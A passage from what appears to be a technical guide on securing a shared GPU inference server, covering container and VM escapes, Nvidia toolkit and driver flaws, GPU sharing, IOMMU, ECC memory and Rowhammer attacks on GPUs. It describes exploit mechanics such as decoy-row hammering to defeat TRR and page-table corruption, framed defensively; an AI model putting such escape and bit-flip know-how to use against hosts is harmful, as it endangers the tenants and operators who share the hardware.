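| Virtual machine with its own GPU | The hypervisor and the host kernel beneath it | Reserved memory, slower starts and a second operating system to patch | Full, with the driver inside the VM; some lightweight VMs support no GPU |

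For GPU work, gVisor's *GPU Support* claims negligible overhead. gVisor achieves this by forwarding the program's requests to the Nvidia driver on the host, so a flaw in that driver may still be reachable. The original design, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), explicitly rules out adding isolation between GPU programs beyond what the driver and hardware provide. gVisor is therefore better suited to isolating the media decoder, which needs no GPU, than to separating two customers on one card.

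In a May 2026 test, a separate kernel kept code exploiting a Linux kernel flaw from reaching the host. *Dirty Frag*, a forum post, compares the flaw's effects in a container and in Firecracker, a program that runs small VMs. The code in the VM had more privileges than the container had, but it could corrupt only the VM's own kernel.

### Why a container with a GPU is a weak boundary

An ordinary container cannot access the GPU. The Nvidia Container Toolkit provides this access by running helper programs on the host, with full administrator (*root*) rights, while the container starts. A bug in these helpers can give the container control of the host.

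The security firm Wiz has found two such mistakes. The first, CVE-2024-0132, let attackers take over the host completely, and iThome's *容器逃逸* reports that Nvidia's first fix was incomplete. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the second, CVE-2025-23266. One of the helpers accepted settings from the container image, so a malicious image could make the helper load the attacker's code. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it.

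The attack arrives inside the image, so a server that isn't reachable from the internet is just as exposed. The firm should patch the workstation first, because that is where people run images from outside. Wiz advises against relying on containers alone to separate tenants (customers or teams that share a machine) and recommends adding a stronger barrier, such as virtualisation.

Nvidia disclosed another serious flaw in the toolkit on 1 July 2026, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). The flaw is a *race condition*, in which an attacker changes something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. It affects versions up to 1.19.0 and could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no practical workaround, so users have to install 1.19.1. Users of Amazon Linux's packages waited 19 days for the fix, which AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297*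 (2026) dates to 20 July. More fixes may follow, since huntr's bug-bounty page *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit* lists two more escape reports from May 2026 as pending.

The GPU driver is the other weak point, and updating the toolkit doesn't fix it. Part of the driver runs in the host's kernel, and every container with GPU access can send it requests. Quarkslab found two bugs in Nvidia's open-source Linux driver that let an ordinary program read and write kernel memory.

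Attackers appear to have used flaws of this kind. On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed that someone had exploited Nvidia driver vulnerabilities to get into containers in its Gwangju data centre. The company later found malware on hypervisors there, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, and some customers' VMs had communicated with an outside system. NHN Cloud hasn't named the flaws or explained how the attacker got from the containers to the hypervisors, so it's unclear whether the driver flaws also gave access to the hypervisors. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) points to five serious driver bugs published on 30 September, but nobody has confirmed a connection.

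### Virtual machines can fail too

*Dirty Frag* counted only one publicly demonstrated escape from KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, but more were soon reported. VPN Central's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* covers an escape on Arm servers. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) reports Januscape, a 16-year-old flaw in KVM on x86 processors, and GajShield describes a similar flaw called Zapscape.

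Januscape and Zapscape threaten hosts that offer untrusted guests *nested virtualisation*, the ability to run further VMs inside a VM. The firm does not need this feature and can turn it off by setting `nested=0` on the kernel module `kvm_intel` or `kvm_amd`.

PwnEscape, a Linux kernel vulnerability from October 2026, was in the host's networking code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a researcher used it against the cloud company Vercel's live Firecracker sandboxes during a security challenge. Each network packet that left the VM could carry about 32 bytes of the host's memory. On his own machines, the researcher also crashed a host with two packets and gained root access to it. There is no sign of real attacks, and Vercel said no one in the challenge had read customer data.

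Sandbox products add flaws of their own, often where they deliberately allow something through the boundary. In September 2026, Docker fixed a critical flaw in Docker Sandboxes on macOS, which runs AI agents in VMs. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) explains that a malicious guest could use symbolic links (files that point to other files) to escape the folder it shared with the host. Nvidia's OpenShell, another sandbox for agents, allows GPU access, restricts file access, filters system calls and blocks all network traffic by default. In August, Nvidia fixed a critical escape from OpenShell and a way around its network rules, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026).

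VMs are still the better choice for separating tenants, because an attacker usually needs a second flaw to get from the guest's kernel to the host. The firm could run the gateway in a small VM without a GPU, and vLLM in a container inside another VM with the eight GPUs. It has to patch the host kernel as urgently as the guests, and share only the folders it needs to.

### Ways to share a GPU

Placing the teams in separate VMs doesn't settle how they share the graphics cards.

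| Method | What separates the users | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing: programs take turns on the card | Separate address spaces, which the driver sets up | The driver, the caches and the total memory; one program can use it all up, and some faults stop every program |
| Hardware partitions: Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Each partition has its own processors, cache and section of memory | The card's firmware and, without VMs, the driver |
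| Virtual GPUs: several VMs use one card | Each VM has a fixed share of memory, and either takes turns or gets a hardware partition | The card and Nvidia's management software on the host |
| One tenant per card | Each VM has a whole card and its own driver | The host; a later tenant also inherits the card's firmware |

Time-slicing is suitable for programs that trust each other. Hardware partitions give much better protection against one user slowing down or crashing another's programs, but only some GPUs support them, mainly data-centre models. GDDR6 workstation cards such as the A6000 do not. Virtual GPUs work on more cards but add software that can itself have flaws. One such flaw, CVE-2025-33220, could let a malicious VM take over the hypervisor, according to eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms*.

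The example firm's workstation has several cards, so the simplest safe arrangement is to give each team its own VM and its own card. The teams then can't borrow each other's unused capacity. Before the firm reassigns a card, it should reset the card and check its firmware version.

### What the IOMMU does

A GPU can read and write the host's memory without going through the CPU. An *input-output memory management unit* (IOMMU) checks each access against tables that the host maintains, and blocks access to addresses the device has no permission to use. When a VM has its own GPU, the IOMMU confines the GPU to that VM's memory. Without the IOMMU, malicious code in the VM could program the GPU to read the host's secrets.

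The IOMMU checks only traffic between the card and the host, so it doesn't separate two programs on the same card. It also wouldn't have stopped the attack through Heterogeneous Memory Management described above, because the driver had allowed the GPU to use the process's memory. Some Rowhammer attacks, which a later section covers, bypass both GPU sharing and the IOMMU.

On Linux, each device group under `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups` has a `type` file that shows how the IOMMU treats the group's devices. The value `identity` means that the devices can reach host memory without the IOMMU restricting them. Some performance guides recommend that setting for devices the host itself uses, so the firm should check it on any server that runs GPU programs outside a VM.

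### Confidential computing

A firm that rents its server also has to trust the cloud provider, whose staff control the hypervisor. *Confidential computing* is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The processor encrypts a VM's memory so that the host can't read it, and recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs have a matching mode that protects data moving to and from the card.

Before sending any secrets, the customer asks for an *attestation*, a statement signed with a key inside the chip. A GPU's attestation shows that a genuine Nvidia chip holds the key, which firmware it runs, and whether its confidential mode is on. It doesn't show that the model is the right one or that the software is free of flaws. A malicious package inside the protected VM can still read keys and prompts.

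Physical attacks have also weakened the guarantee. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on servers with DDR5 memory. Someone with access to the machine places a device between the memory and the processor and records the encrypted traffic. The attacker then builds a dictionary by matching encrypted values to likely originals (Intel, 2025). The earlier WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked on servers with DDR4.

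The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers used it to extract the keys that some processors use to sign attestations. With those keys, they could run AI workloads without protection while Nvidia's GPU attestation still appeared valid. Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks as out of scope for their products, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Confidential computing therefore helps against a compromised hypervisor or a curious remote administrator, but the firm still has to trust anyone who can open the server.

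### Testing the boundary

The firm can test most of this without any exploit. It should run a short script inside each component, with that component's own rights, and confirm that all of these attempts fail:

- connecting to an outside test server, by name and by numeric address
- looking up a DNS name that isn't on the allow-list
- requesting credentials from the cloud's metadata service
- writing to the model directory
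- reading a marked test file that belongs to another component
- starting a shell, in components that never need one
- listing or using a GPU that belongs to another team

The script should also make one permitted request, because a component with no working network would pass several of these tests even if the rules weren't in force. The firm should rerun the script after every change to the driver, toolkit, container settings or host kernel. Passing shows that the rules are in force, but it can't rule out an unknown escape, so the firm also needs alarms.

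A blocked connection or system call means that the boundary held, but something inside it is behaving unexpectedly and is worth investigating. Signs outside the boundary are more serious, including an unexpected root process or file on the host, a credential used from an unfamiliar address, and one VM's memory or files appearing in another VM. An unexplained host crash is also worth investigating, since a failed escape can cause one. IOMMU faults in the kernel log are worth investigating too, though faulty drivers also cause them.

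The firm can get a clearer signal by planting a fake provider or cloud key in the gateway's environment, where a credential stealer would look, and setting an alert for any attempt to use it. No legitimate program uses that key, so false alarms should be rare.

Outbound traffic is worth monitoring on GPU hosts and hypervisors as well as in containers. In the NHN Cloud case, investigators found traces of communication between customers' VMs and an outside system. KBY Technologies recommends investigating any training host that suddenly contacts unfamiliar addresses. A separate firewall should record this traffic and send its logs to another machine, because an attacker with root access to the host can erase logs stored there.

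If the host shows signs of an escape, the firm should treat every container and VM on it as compromised and respond as it would to a malicious release, but for the whole host. Restarting one container would not remove the attacker's access to the host.

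## Error-correcting memory: how it works, switching it on and reading its counters

A defective memory cell can change a model's weights even when isolation keeps other programs from reaching them. *Error-correcting code* (ECC) memory repairs most such changes. It stores extra *check bits* with the data and uses them on every read to check for flipped bits. The most common kind, SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection), corrects any one flipped bit in a block and detects any two. If three or more bits flip, it may return wrong data and report success.

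### A worked example with four data bits

An extended Hamming code stores four data bits in a block of eight, numbered 0 to 7. The data goes into bits 3, 5, 6 and 7. The memory controller sets the other four bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

| Check | Bits in the group | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 2 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |
| Overall | All eight | None |

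Suppose the data is 1011. Bits 3, 5 and 7 hold 1, 0 and 1, which is an even number of ones, so bit 1 is 0. Bits 3, 6 and 7 hold three ones, so bit 2 has to be 1. By the same rule, bits 4 and 0 are both 0. The block, from bit 0 to bit 7, is 00110011.

On each read, the controller recounts the ones in every group, and a check fails if its count is odd. After a single flip, the values of the failed checks add up to the number of the flipped bit. For example, if bit 6 flips, the checks on groups B and C fail, and their values, 2 and 4, add up to 6. The overall check shows whether the number of flips is odd or even.

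| Flipped bits | Block as read | Failed checks | Position | Overall check | What the controller does | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00110011 | None | 0 | Passes | Nothing | 1011 |
| 6 | 00110001 | B, C | 6 | Fails | Flips bit 6 back | 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 00100001 | A, C | 5 | Passes | Reports an uncorrectable error | None |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 00100000 | B | 2 | Fails | Flips bit 2 | 0000 |

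With two flips, the failed checks point to bit 5, which is intact. But the overall check passes, which can't happen after a single flip, so the controller doesn't correct anything. Three flips make the overall check fail, just as one flip does, so the controller flips a fourth bit, returns 0000 instead of 1011, and counts the event as a corrected error.

Every triple error in this small code ends that way, because the checks can only point to positions 0 to 7, and the code has a bit at each of them. When four bits flip, 14 of the 70 possible combinations pass every check.

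### Why a 72-bit block catches some triple errors

Larger blocks need proportionally fewer check bits, so ECC doesn't require doubling the memory, which would be far too expensive. A common layout protects 64 data bits with 8 check bits. Seven checks give the position of a flipped bit, and the eighth is the overall check.

Seven checks can point to 128 different positions, but the block has only 72 bits. After a triple error, the controller miscorrects if the checks point to a real bit. If they point to one of the 56 unused positions, it reports an uncorrectable error, because a single flip can't produce that result.

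How often this helps depends on how the designer assigns the position numbers. If the bits were numbered from 0 to 71, 76% of triple errors would lead to a miscorrection, because any three numbers below 64 combine to another number below 64. Spreading the numbers out brings the miscorrection rate close to 72/128, or 56%. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a measured rate of about 55%. SECDED gives wrong data for more than half of all triple errors, and the error counter doesn't distinguish these from successful corrections.

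### Errors in neighbouring bits

Neighbouring memory cells share circuits, so one fault can damage several bits at once. This makes three flips in one block more likely than if bits flipped independently, in which case they would be extremely rare. Kim and colleagues describe how a fault in a shared row driver in DDR5, the current memory for server CPUs, can corrupt up to 16 bits of a single access.

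Nvidia's researchers studied such errors in 2021 by exposing a data-centre GPU with HBM2 memory to a neutron beam, which produces years' worth of radiation errors in a short time. According to *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, the beam also damaged some memory cells, and the researchers had to filter out the errors this caused. The remaining multi-bit errors followed the physical layout of the memory. The researchers designed new codes around these patterns and estimated that the best would reduce the risk of silent data corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED. The codes would also cut uncorrectable errors by a factor of up to 7.87, with no additional check bits.

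These estimates apply to radiation errors in one older type of memory, and worn cells may fail in other patterns. However, the general approach has reached products such as HBM4, which can correct a group of 16 neighbouring bits inside the memory chip.

### Where an accelerator checks its data

Modern accelerators use several kinds of ECC, each covering a different part of the data's path:

| Location | What it protects | What it misses |
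|---|---|---|
| Inside the memory chip (on-die ECC) | Stored bits | Faults in the connections outside the chip |
| On the link between chip and controller | Data in transit, which the sender can transmit again | Bits that flip in storage |
| In the memory controller (system ECC) | The whole path from a write to a later read | Error patterns too large for its code |
| In caches and registers | Data on the processor | Some structures have only *parity*, one check bit that detects a flip but can't correct it |

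These layers can interfere with one another. In an analysis cited by Kim and colleagues, on-die ECC that could correct one flip but not reliably detect two turned about 45% of double errors into triple errors. SECDED in the controller then miscorrected about 55% of those, so roughly a quarter of double errors silently produced wrong data. SECDED alone would have detected every double error. DDR5 has a design rule that keeps such miscorrections within a small region, where a stronger code in the controller can still repair them. HBM4 has no such rule, but Cerberus, the research design by Kim and colleagues, adds one and shares a single set of check bits among all the layers.

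A server CPU's memory module spreads each block of data over many chips, so with a suitable code the module can survive the loss of a whole chip. HBM lacks this protection because each access gets all its data from one device, leaving nothing to rebuild the data from if that device fails.

The example firm owns both kinds of card that matter here:

| Card | Memory | ECC |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | HBM | On by default |
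| A6000 and similar workstation cards | GDDR6 | Optional, so the operator has to check |
| RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | On-die correction |
| Many older consumer cards | GDDR | None |

On-die correction happens inside the memory chip and is separate from the ECC setting in the driver. Memory makers deliberately hide most of its corrections, as Kim and colleagues explain, so bits may have flipped even when a counter reads zero.

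### Replacing bad rows

When system ECC finds an error that it can't correct, the GPU has to stop the bad value from spreading and avoid using the faulty cells again. NVIDIA (2023) describes the sequence on the A100 and H100:

1. The driver ends the program that read the bad data. Other programs on the card carry on (*error containment*).
2. It marks the affected page of memory as unusable, so no program receives it again (*page offlining*).
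3. It records which row of memory cells is faulty.
4. At the next GPU reset, the hardware permanently replaces that row with a spare (*row remapping*), and the page becomes usable again.

Workstation cards of the same generation have row remapping but lack the first two features. So if the firm's two teams share one A6000, an uncorrectable error caused by one team's data could also stop the other team's work. This is another reason to give each team its own card.

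A GPU can remap up to 512 rows, but only eight in any one *bank*, a separately addressed section of memory. The ninth bad row in a bank is therefore a failure, even if every other bank still has all its spares. According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, newer Blackwell cards also switch to a spare memory channel, if they have one, on the third remapping attempt in a bank.

GPUs from before 2020 use *page retirement* instead. After a double-bit error, the driver permanently stops using the affected memory page, and it can retire up to 64 pages. According to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, replacing rows in hardware avoids the holes that retirement leaves in usable memory.

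### How often errors occur

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, collected ECC logs from three American supercomputers, covering 67.77 million GPU-hours. Nearly all the GPUs were A100s:

| Supercomputer | GPUs | GPUs with corrected single-bit errors | GPUs with double-bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 849 | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Polaris | 2,240 | Not recorded | 3.0% |
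| Perlmutter | 7,604 | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Most cards had no errors, while a few had enormous numbers. Perlmutter recorded 1.4 million single-bit errors in one day, and Delta recorded about 300 errors a minute for eight hours. Almost no card therefore had an error rate close to the average, which was 2.83 errors per GPU per day on Perlmutter.

The rate of double-bit errors on Polaris was over 2,500 times that on Delta, though both use similar GPUs. Delta's rate is very uncertain because it had only two such events. Polaris recorded 44 events on 68 GPUs, so some events affected several cards at once and may have had a common cause. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link between errors and temperature, power or utilisation.

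Single-bit errors predict double-bit errors to some extent. On Perlmutter, 29 of the 344 GPUs with single-bit errors also had double-bit errors, compared with 6 of the other 7,260. A GPU with single-bit errors was therefore about 100 times as likely to have double-bit errors. However, both kinds usually appeared on the same day, so the warning often comes late.

Newer cards have more memory and seem to have more errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) compared 448 A100s with 608 H100s at the organisation that runs Delta. On average, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error every 88,768 hours, or about ten years, and an A100 had one every 32 years. At the H100 rate, the firm's eight-GPU server would have one about every 15 months, compared with the four years suggested by Meta's Llama 3 run.

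The comparison is based on only 24 errors for the H100 and 34 for the A100. Seventeen of the H100's were double-bit errors, compared with only one of the A100's. The A100's other 33 were repeated single-bit errors at the same address, which Nvidia's driver also treats as uncorrectable. The H100s were new and ran for only 146 days of the study, so early defects may have raised their error rate.

Cui and colleagues estimate that row remapping and containment limited the effects of 92% of uncorrectable errors on the H100. The estimate may be optimistic, because the same logs list 19 uncontained errors on these cards and only 14 contained ones. Even a contained error ends the affected program. In one case the server was back after two minutes, but in another, draining the server and resetting the GPU took 19 hours. During such an outage, the firm's gateway could send requests to an outside provider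 if its customer contracts allow this.

### What interrupted Meta's training runs

Training a large model is a severe test of memory because an error on one GPU can stop thousands of others. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives Meta's figures for a newer run on about 32,000 GPUs:

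| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Newer run, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (HBM3) | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%), including other numerical errors |
| All other causes | 193 (46.1%) | 64.2% |

3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* gives the counts for faulty GPUs and memory in the first run. It lists the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The share for silent data corruption comes from *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) and corresponds to a count of six.

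The HBM3 interruptions are partly a success for ECC, because it stopped the job when it might otherwise have trained on wrong numbers. Corrected errors don't appear in the table because they don't interrupt the job. Between the two runs, Meta reduced faulty GPUs by fixing particular failures and removing bad cards quickly, and memory became the largest single cause of interruptions.

The rise in silent corruption is harder to interpret because the newer category also includes calculations that produced invalid numbers, and Meta traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. Both columns include only corruption that somebody noticed. Much of the corruption may come from faulty arithmetic units, which memory ECC can't check.

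### What ECC costs and whether models need it

HBM has dedicated space for check bits, but a GDDR6 card has to keep them in ordinary memory, which takes up capacity and requires extra accesses. On the A6000, *GPUHammer* reports that ECC slows machine-learning inference by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory. That is 3 of the card's 48 GB, so a model that only just fits with ECC off may not fit with it on.

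A bit flip in the top exponent bit can ruin a language model, although a random flip reduces its accuracy only slightly on average (see the first section). The argument for leaving ECC off is that neural networks tolerate such random errors. Ko and colleagues propose approximate correction as a compromise for neural networks. It limits how wrong a value can be but doesn't always restore it exactly.

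The effect of an error also depends on where in memory it occurs. In *Data-centric Reliability Management in GPUs*, Kadam, Smirni and Jog injected errors of two to four bits into programs on a simulated GPU. A small image classifier read its most-used block of memory 4,732 times as often as its least-used block. Errors in heavily read blocks were much more likely to produce wrong outputs. Keeping spare copies of only those blocks cut silent wrong results by 99% on average across the tested programs, and slowed the programs by 1.2% for error detection or 3.4% for error correction.

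This suggests that a small amount of well-placed protection could do much of what ECC does, although Kadam and colleagues assumed that SECDED was already on and looked only at the errors that get past it. Their result also may not apply to large language models. Most of these read nearly all their weights for every token, or at least all the weights in the parts they activate, so they may have no small set of heavily read blocks.

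GPU memory also holds addresses and program code, which have no such tolerance. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) traced 200 silent corruptions in language models back to the faulty instructions. Wrong numbers, mostly far from the correct values, caused 89% of them. In the other 11%, the program read or wrote at the wrong address. The faults were injected into the processor, not memory, but a flipped bit in a stored address can also make a program use the wrong address.

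Such errors can also crash the program. In neutron-beam tests reported in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues, 2021), ECC reduced crashes from illegal addresses by up to 92% on one older Nvidia generation and 98% on another. But it increased failures to launch GPU code, so the total improvement was smaller.

Experiments on error tolerance usually inject one or a few random bit flips, whereas errors in the field come in bursts on a few bad cards. Many errors in a burst probably come from the same faulty cell being read repeatedly, so the number of damaged weights may be small. But without ECC, those weights would stay wrong, and the operator would have no counter to show that the card was failing.

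The firm should therefore turn ECC on for every card that serves customers or that several people share. The risk of deliberate bit flips is enough to justify ECC on the shared workstation, since it corrected all the flips that GPUHammer produced. Leaving ECC off is reasonable on a card that one person uses for experiments, if that person can rerun any experiment that gives a surprising result.

### Turning ECC on and recording the counters

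The driver's command-line tool, `nvidia-smi`, covers most of the work:

1. **Check the setting.** `nvidia-smi -q -d ECC` shows the current ECC mode and the error counts for every card. A card without ECC shows "N/A". On a Windows workstation, NVIDIA's *Change ECC State* describes the same setting in the control panel.
2. **Turn ECC on.** An administrator runs `nvidia-smi -e 1` and restarts the machine. Until then, the new mode appears only as "pending".
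3. **Check again after the restart**, and test whether the model still fits in memory at the largest batch size the service allows.
4. **Record the counters.** A monitoring program should save the corrected and uncorrected counts, together with each card's serial number. *Volatile* counts start again when the driver reloads, while *aggregate* counts cover the card's lifetime.
5. **Record the spare rows.** `nvidia-smi -q -d ROW_REMAPPER` shows how many rows the card has replaced, whether a replacement is waiting for a reset, and whether one has failed. For GPUs from before 2020, Lenovo's *GPU problems* gives `PAGE_RETIREMENT` as the option to use.

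Reading the counters once a minute is enough. Zhu and colleagues found that even hourly readings showed the large bursts on Delta, but more frequent readings let an operator react sooner. The firm doesn't have to write its own check for pending and failed row replacements, because Meta publishes one called *row_remap* (from Facebook Research).

The host needs a separate check because the weights pass through its memory on the way to the GPU. On Linux, `dmidecode -t memory` shows whether the installed modules and the board support ECC, and the kernel's error counts are under `/sys/devices/system/edac/mc`. DDR5 modules without system ECC still correct some errors inside each chip. Sellers sometimes advertise this simply as ECC, but it doesn't protect data moving between the module and the processor.

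### Thresholds and retiring a card

Nvidia's driver writes numbered *Xid* messages to the system log when something goes wrong. Using the meanings that NVIDIA gives, the firm could respond as follows:

| Signal | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A few corrected errors | Normal | Record them |
| More than ten corrected errors on one card in a day | Unusual for a small server | Alert someone and plan a reset |
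| Hundreds of corrected errors in an hour | Probably a failing cell, possibly an attack | Move work to another card and run diagnostics |
| Xid 94 | An uncorrectable error that the driver contained | Restart the affected program |
| Xid 63, or a pending row replacement | The card has recorded a row for replacement | Reset the card at the next maintenance window |
| Xid 95 | An uncorrectable error that the driver did not contain | Stop every program on the card, reset it at once and treat recent outputs as suspect |
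| Xid 64 | The card could not record a row for replacement | Take the card out of service and run diagnostics |
| Row-remapping failure flag | A bank or the whole card has run out of replacements, or a replaced row has failed again | Take the card out of service |

The two thresholds for corrected errors are judgements, since Nvidia sets no limit for them. They are strict because errors are uncommon, and on 71% of days none of Delta's 849 GPUs had a single-bit error. Alerts should use recent counts rather than the lifetime total. Most affected GPUs in the study by Zhu and colleagues had errors for only one to three weeks, so an old burst is weak evidence of a card's condition today.

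Some operators remove a card after any uncorrectable error. This is safer, but when errors are contained, it also removes cards that a reset would have repaired. A sensible compromise is to reset the card, test it, and remove it if another uncorrectable error follows within a few weeks.

Cache errors need their own limit because background radiation occasionally causes uncorrectable errors in parts of the cache that have only parity, even on healthy cards. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* currently sets the limit at four distinct errors in one bank of parity-protected cache, or two in a bank with SECDED. Above either limit, the card sets a flag, and NVIDIA's diagnostic tool determines whether the card qualifies for replacement.

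The same tool has to confirm a row-remapping failure, so the firm should save the logs and run the tool before sending a card back. NVIDIA's *Tesla RMA Submission Process*, written for older data-centre cards, also rules out returns for faults that occur only with ECC off. Until the replacement arrives, the firm should physically remove the bad card or block it in the scheduler, because an automatic restart could put it back into service. The firm then has to reload the model from its signed files on disk, since a copy saved from the faulty card's memory could contain the errors that led to the card's removal.

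## Bit flips caused on purpose: Rowhammer against GPUs and models

A burst of memory errors usually means a cell is failing, but someone may be causing them on purpose. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program flips bits in memory it has no permission to write by accessing its own memory very often. Researchers first used this to ruin models on an Nvidia graphics card in 2025. By August 2026, they could take over the whole computer, even with ECC on.

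The attacker has to run code on the GPU. Customers who only send prompts to the firm's server can't do this, but both teams on the shared workstation can, and so can any malicious package they install.

### How hammering one row flips bits in the next

A memory cell holds a bit as electric charge. The charge leaks away, so GDDR6 memory *refreshes* every row of cells at least once every 32 milliseconds, restoring the charge. To read any data, the chip must activate the whole row that contains it, and each activation makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates a row often enough before the next refresh, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit.

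An attacker has plenty of time to flip the weakest cells before they are refreshed. *GPUHammer* puts the maximum at about 500,000 row activations per refresh period in one bank of an A6000, and the weakest cells that *GPUThor* found on such a card flipped after about 12,300.

The memory's built-in defence, *target row refresh* (TRR), tracks rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But on these cards it can track only about 16 rows per bank, so an attacker can overload it by also accessing many *decoy* rows. GPUHammer used up to 23 decoys for each row it hammered, and accessed them all equally often. That left only about 17,000 activations per refresh period for the hammered row, barely more than it takes to flip bits in the weakest cells.

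### GPUHammer: eight flips

GPUHammer therefore found very few flips. On an A6000 with ECC off, it produced eight across four banks, with at least one in each.

In the researchers' scenario, two users take turns on one GPU. The attacker searches their own memory for cells that flip, then gets the other user's weights placed in those cells. Flipping the top exponent bit of one float16 weight cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points.

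ECC stopped the attack. In July 2025, Nvidia pointed to this result in a security notice and recommended ECC.

### Three attacks on page tables

Three attacks published in 2026 target the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones. If a bit flip changes an entry so that it points to another page table, the attacker can edit that table and gain access to all of the GPU's memory, including other users' prompts and weights. Each entry also has a field that marks whether the address is in the GPU's memory or the host's, and the attacker can change it to direct the GPU to the host's memory.

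The IOMMU, which restricts what a GPU can access on the host, should block this last step. Whether it does depends on the attack.

GDDRHammer and GeForge work only with the IOMMU off, which Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes as the default BIOS setting. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards from two GPU generations and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable, so GPUHammer's results weren't due to one defective card. They also demonstrated read and write access to all of the host's memory, which is enough to take over the host, although Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* states that GDDRHammer can't do this.

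GPUBreach also works with the IOMMU enabled. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to certain buffers in host memory because the driver uses them to communicate with the card. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPUBreach corrupts the driver's data in these buffers, which triggers memory-safety bugs in the driver and gives the attacker root access. *GPUBreach* shows that driver flaws can defeat the protection of a correctly configured IOMMU. An update can fix such driver bugs, but it can't prevent the bit flips.

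| Attack | Flips per bank on an A6000, ECC off | Works with the IOMMU on | Works with ECC on | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 2 | Yes, since it stays on the card | No | Damage to another user's model |
| GeForge (2026) | 2.2 | No | No | The host's memory |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 5.6 | Yes | No | Root access to the host |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 129 | No | No | The host's memory |
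| GPUThor (2026) | 14,311 | Yes | Yes | Root access to the host |

### How GPUThor defeated ECC

GPUThor hammers the important row much more often than the decoys. Attacks on ordinary computer memory had done this for years, but GPUs merge repeated accesses to one row, so the extra accesses had no effect. The researchers found a way to keep these accesses separate. They also found that TRR on these cards acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals of about two microseconds each, so an attacker can hammer hard for a while and then access only decoys.

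The hammered row now gets up to 110,000 activations per refresh period, 6.6 times as many as before. The number of flips rises by a much larger factor, because far more cells fail at 110,000 activations than at 17,000. When the researchers repeated GPUHammer's method in four banks of an A6000, it produced 22 flips, while GPUThor produced 57,247. With ECC off, the time needed to take over the computer fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

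With this many flips, two or three sometimes hit the same block of data. The researchers infer that these cards protect each 16-byte block with one byte of check bits. With that scheme, three flips in one block can pass as a successful correction.

One such silent error in a page table gave the researchers root access to the host, with both ECC and the IOMMU on. They could also exploit double flips, even though ECC detects these, because the driver then takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program and the GPU keeps using the corrupted page table until it does. This attack needs less than one millisecond, but the researchers showed it only with the IOMMU off.

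The results on the A6000 are a good reason to use ECC and the IOMMU together. With ECC on, the researchers found 95 uncorrected errors, 27 of which were suitable for a takeover. They could in principle use all 27 with the IOMMU off, but with it on they demonstrated only one route, which used the single silent error.

One silent error on one card is weak evidence of how often this attack would work. But the researchers hammered only four banks, and their figures imply that the card has 384, so a patient attacker would probably find more such errors.

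Crashing the card is easier, because these workstation models lack error containment. GPUThor averaged about one uncorrectable error an hour. With 18 minutes for each recovery, a server would be down 22.7% of the time. The ninth error in a bank, which took less than 18 hours to reach, also sets the row-remapping failure flag, which normally marks a card as defective. The firm should therefore check which programs were running when the errors appeared before it returns a shared card under warranty.

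### Which results had ECC on

News reports disagree about this, but the paper settles it:

| Result | Cards | ECC |
|---|---|---|
| 72,768 to 377,552 flips per gigabyte | A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Off |
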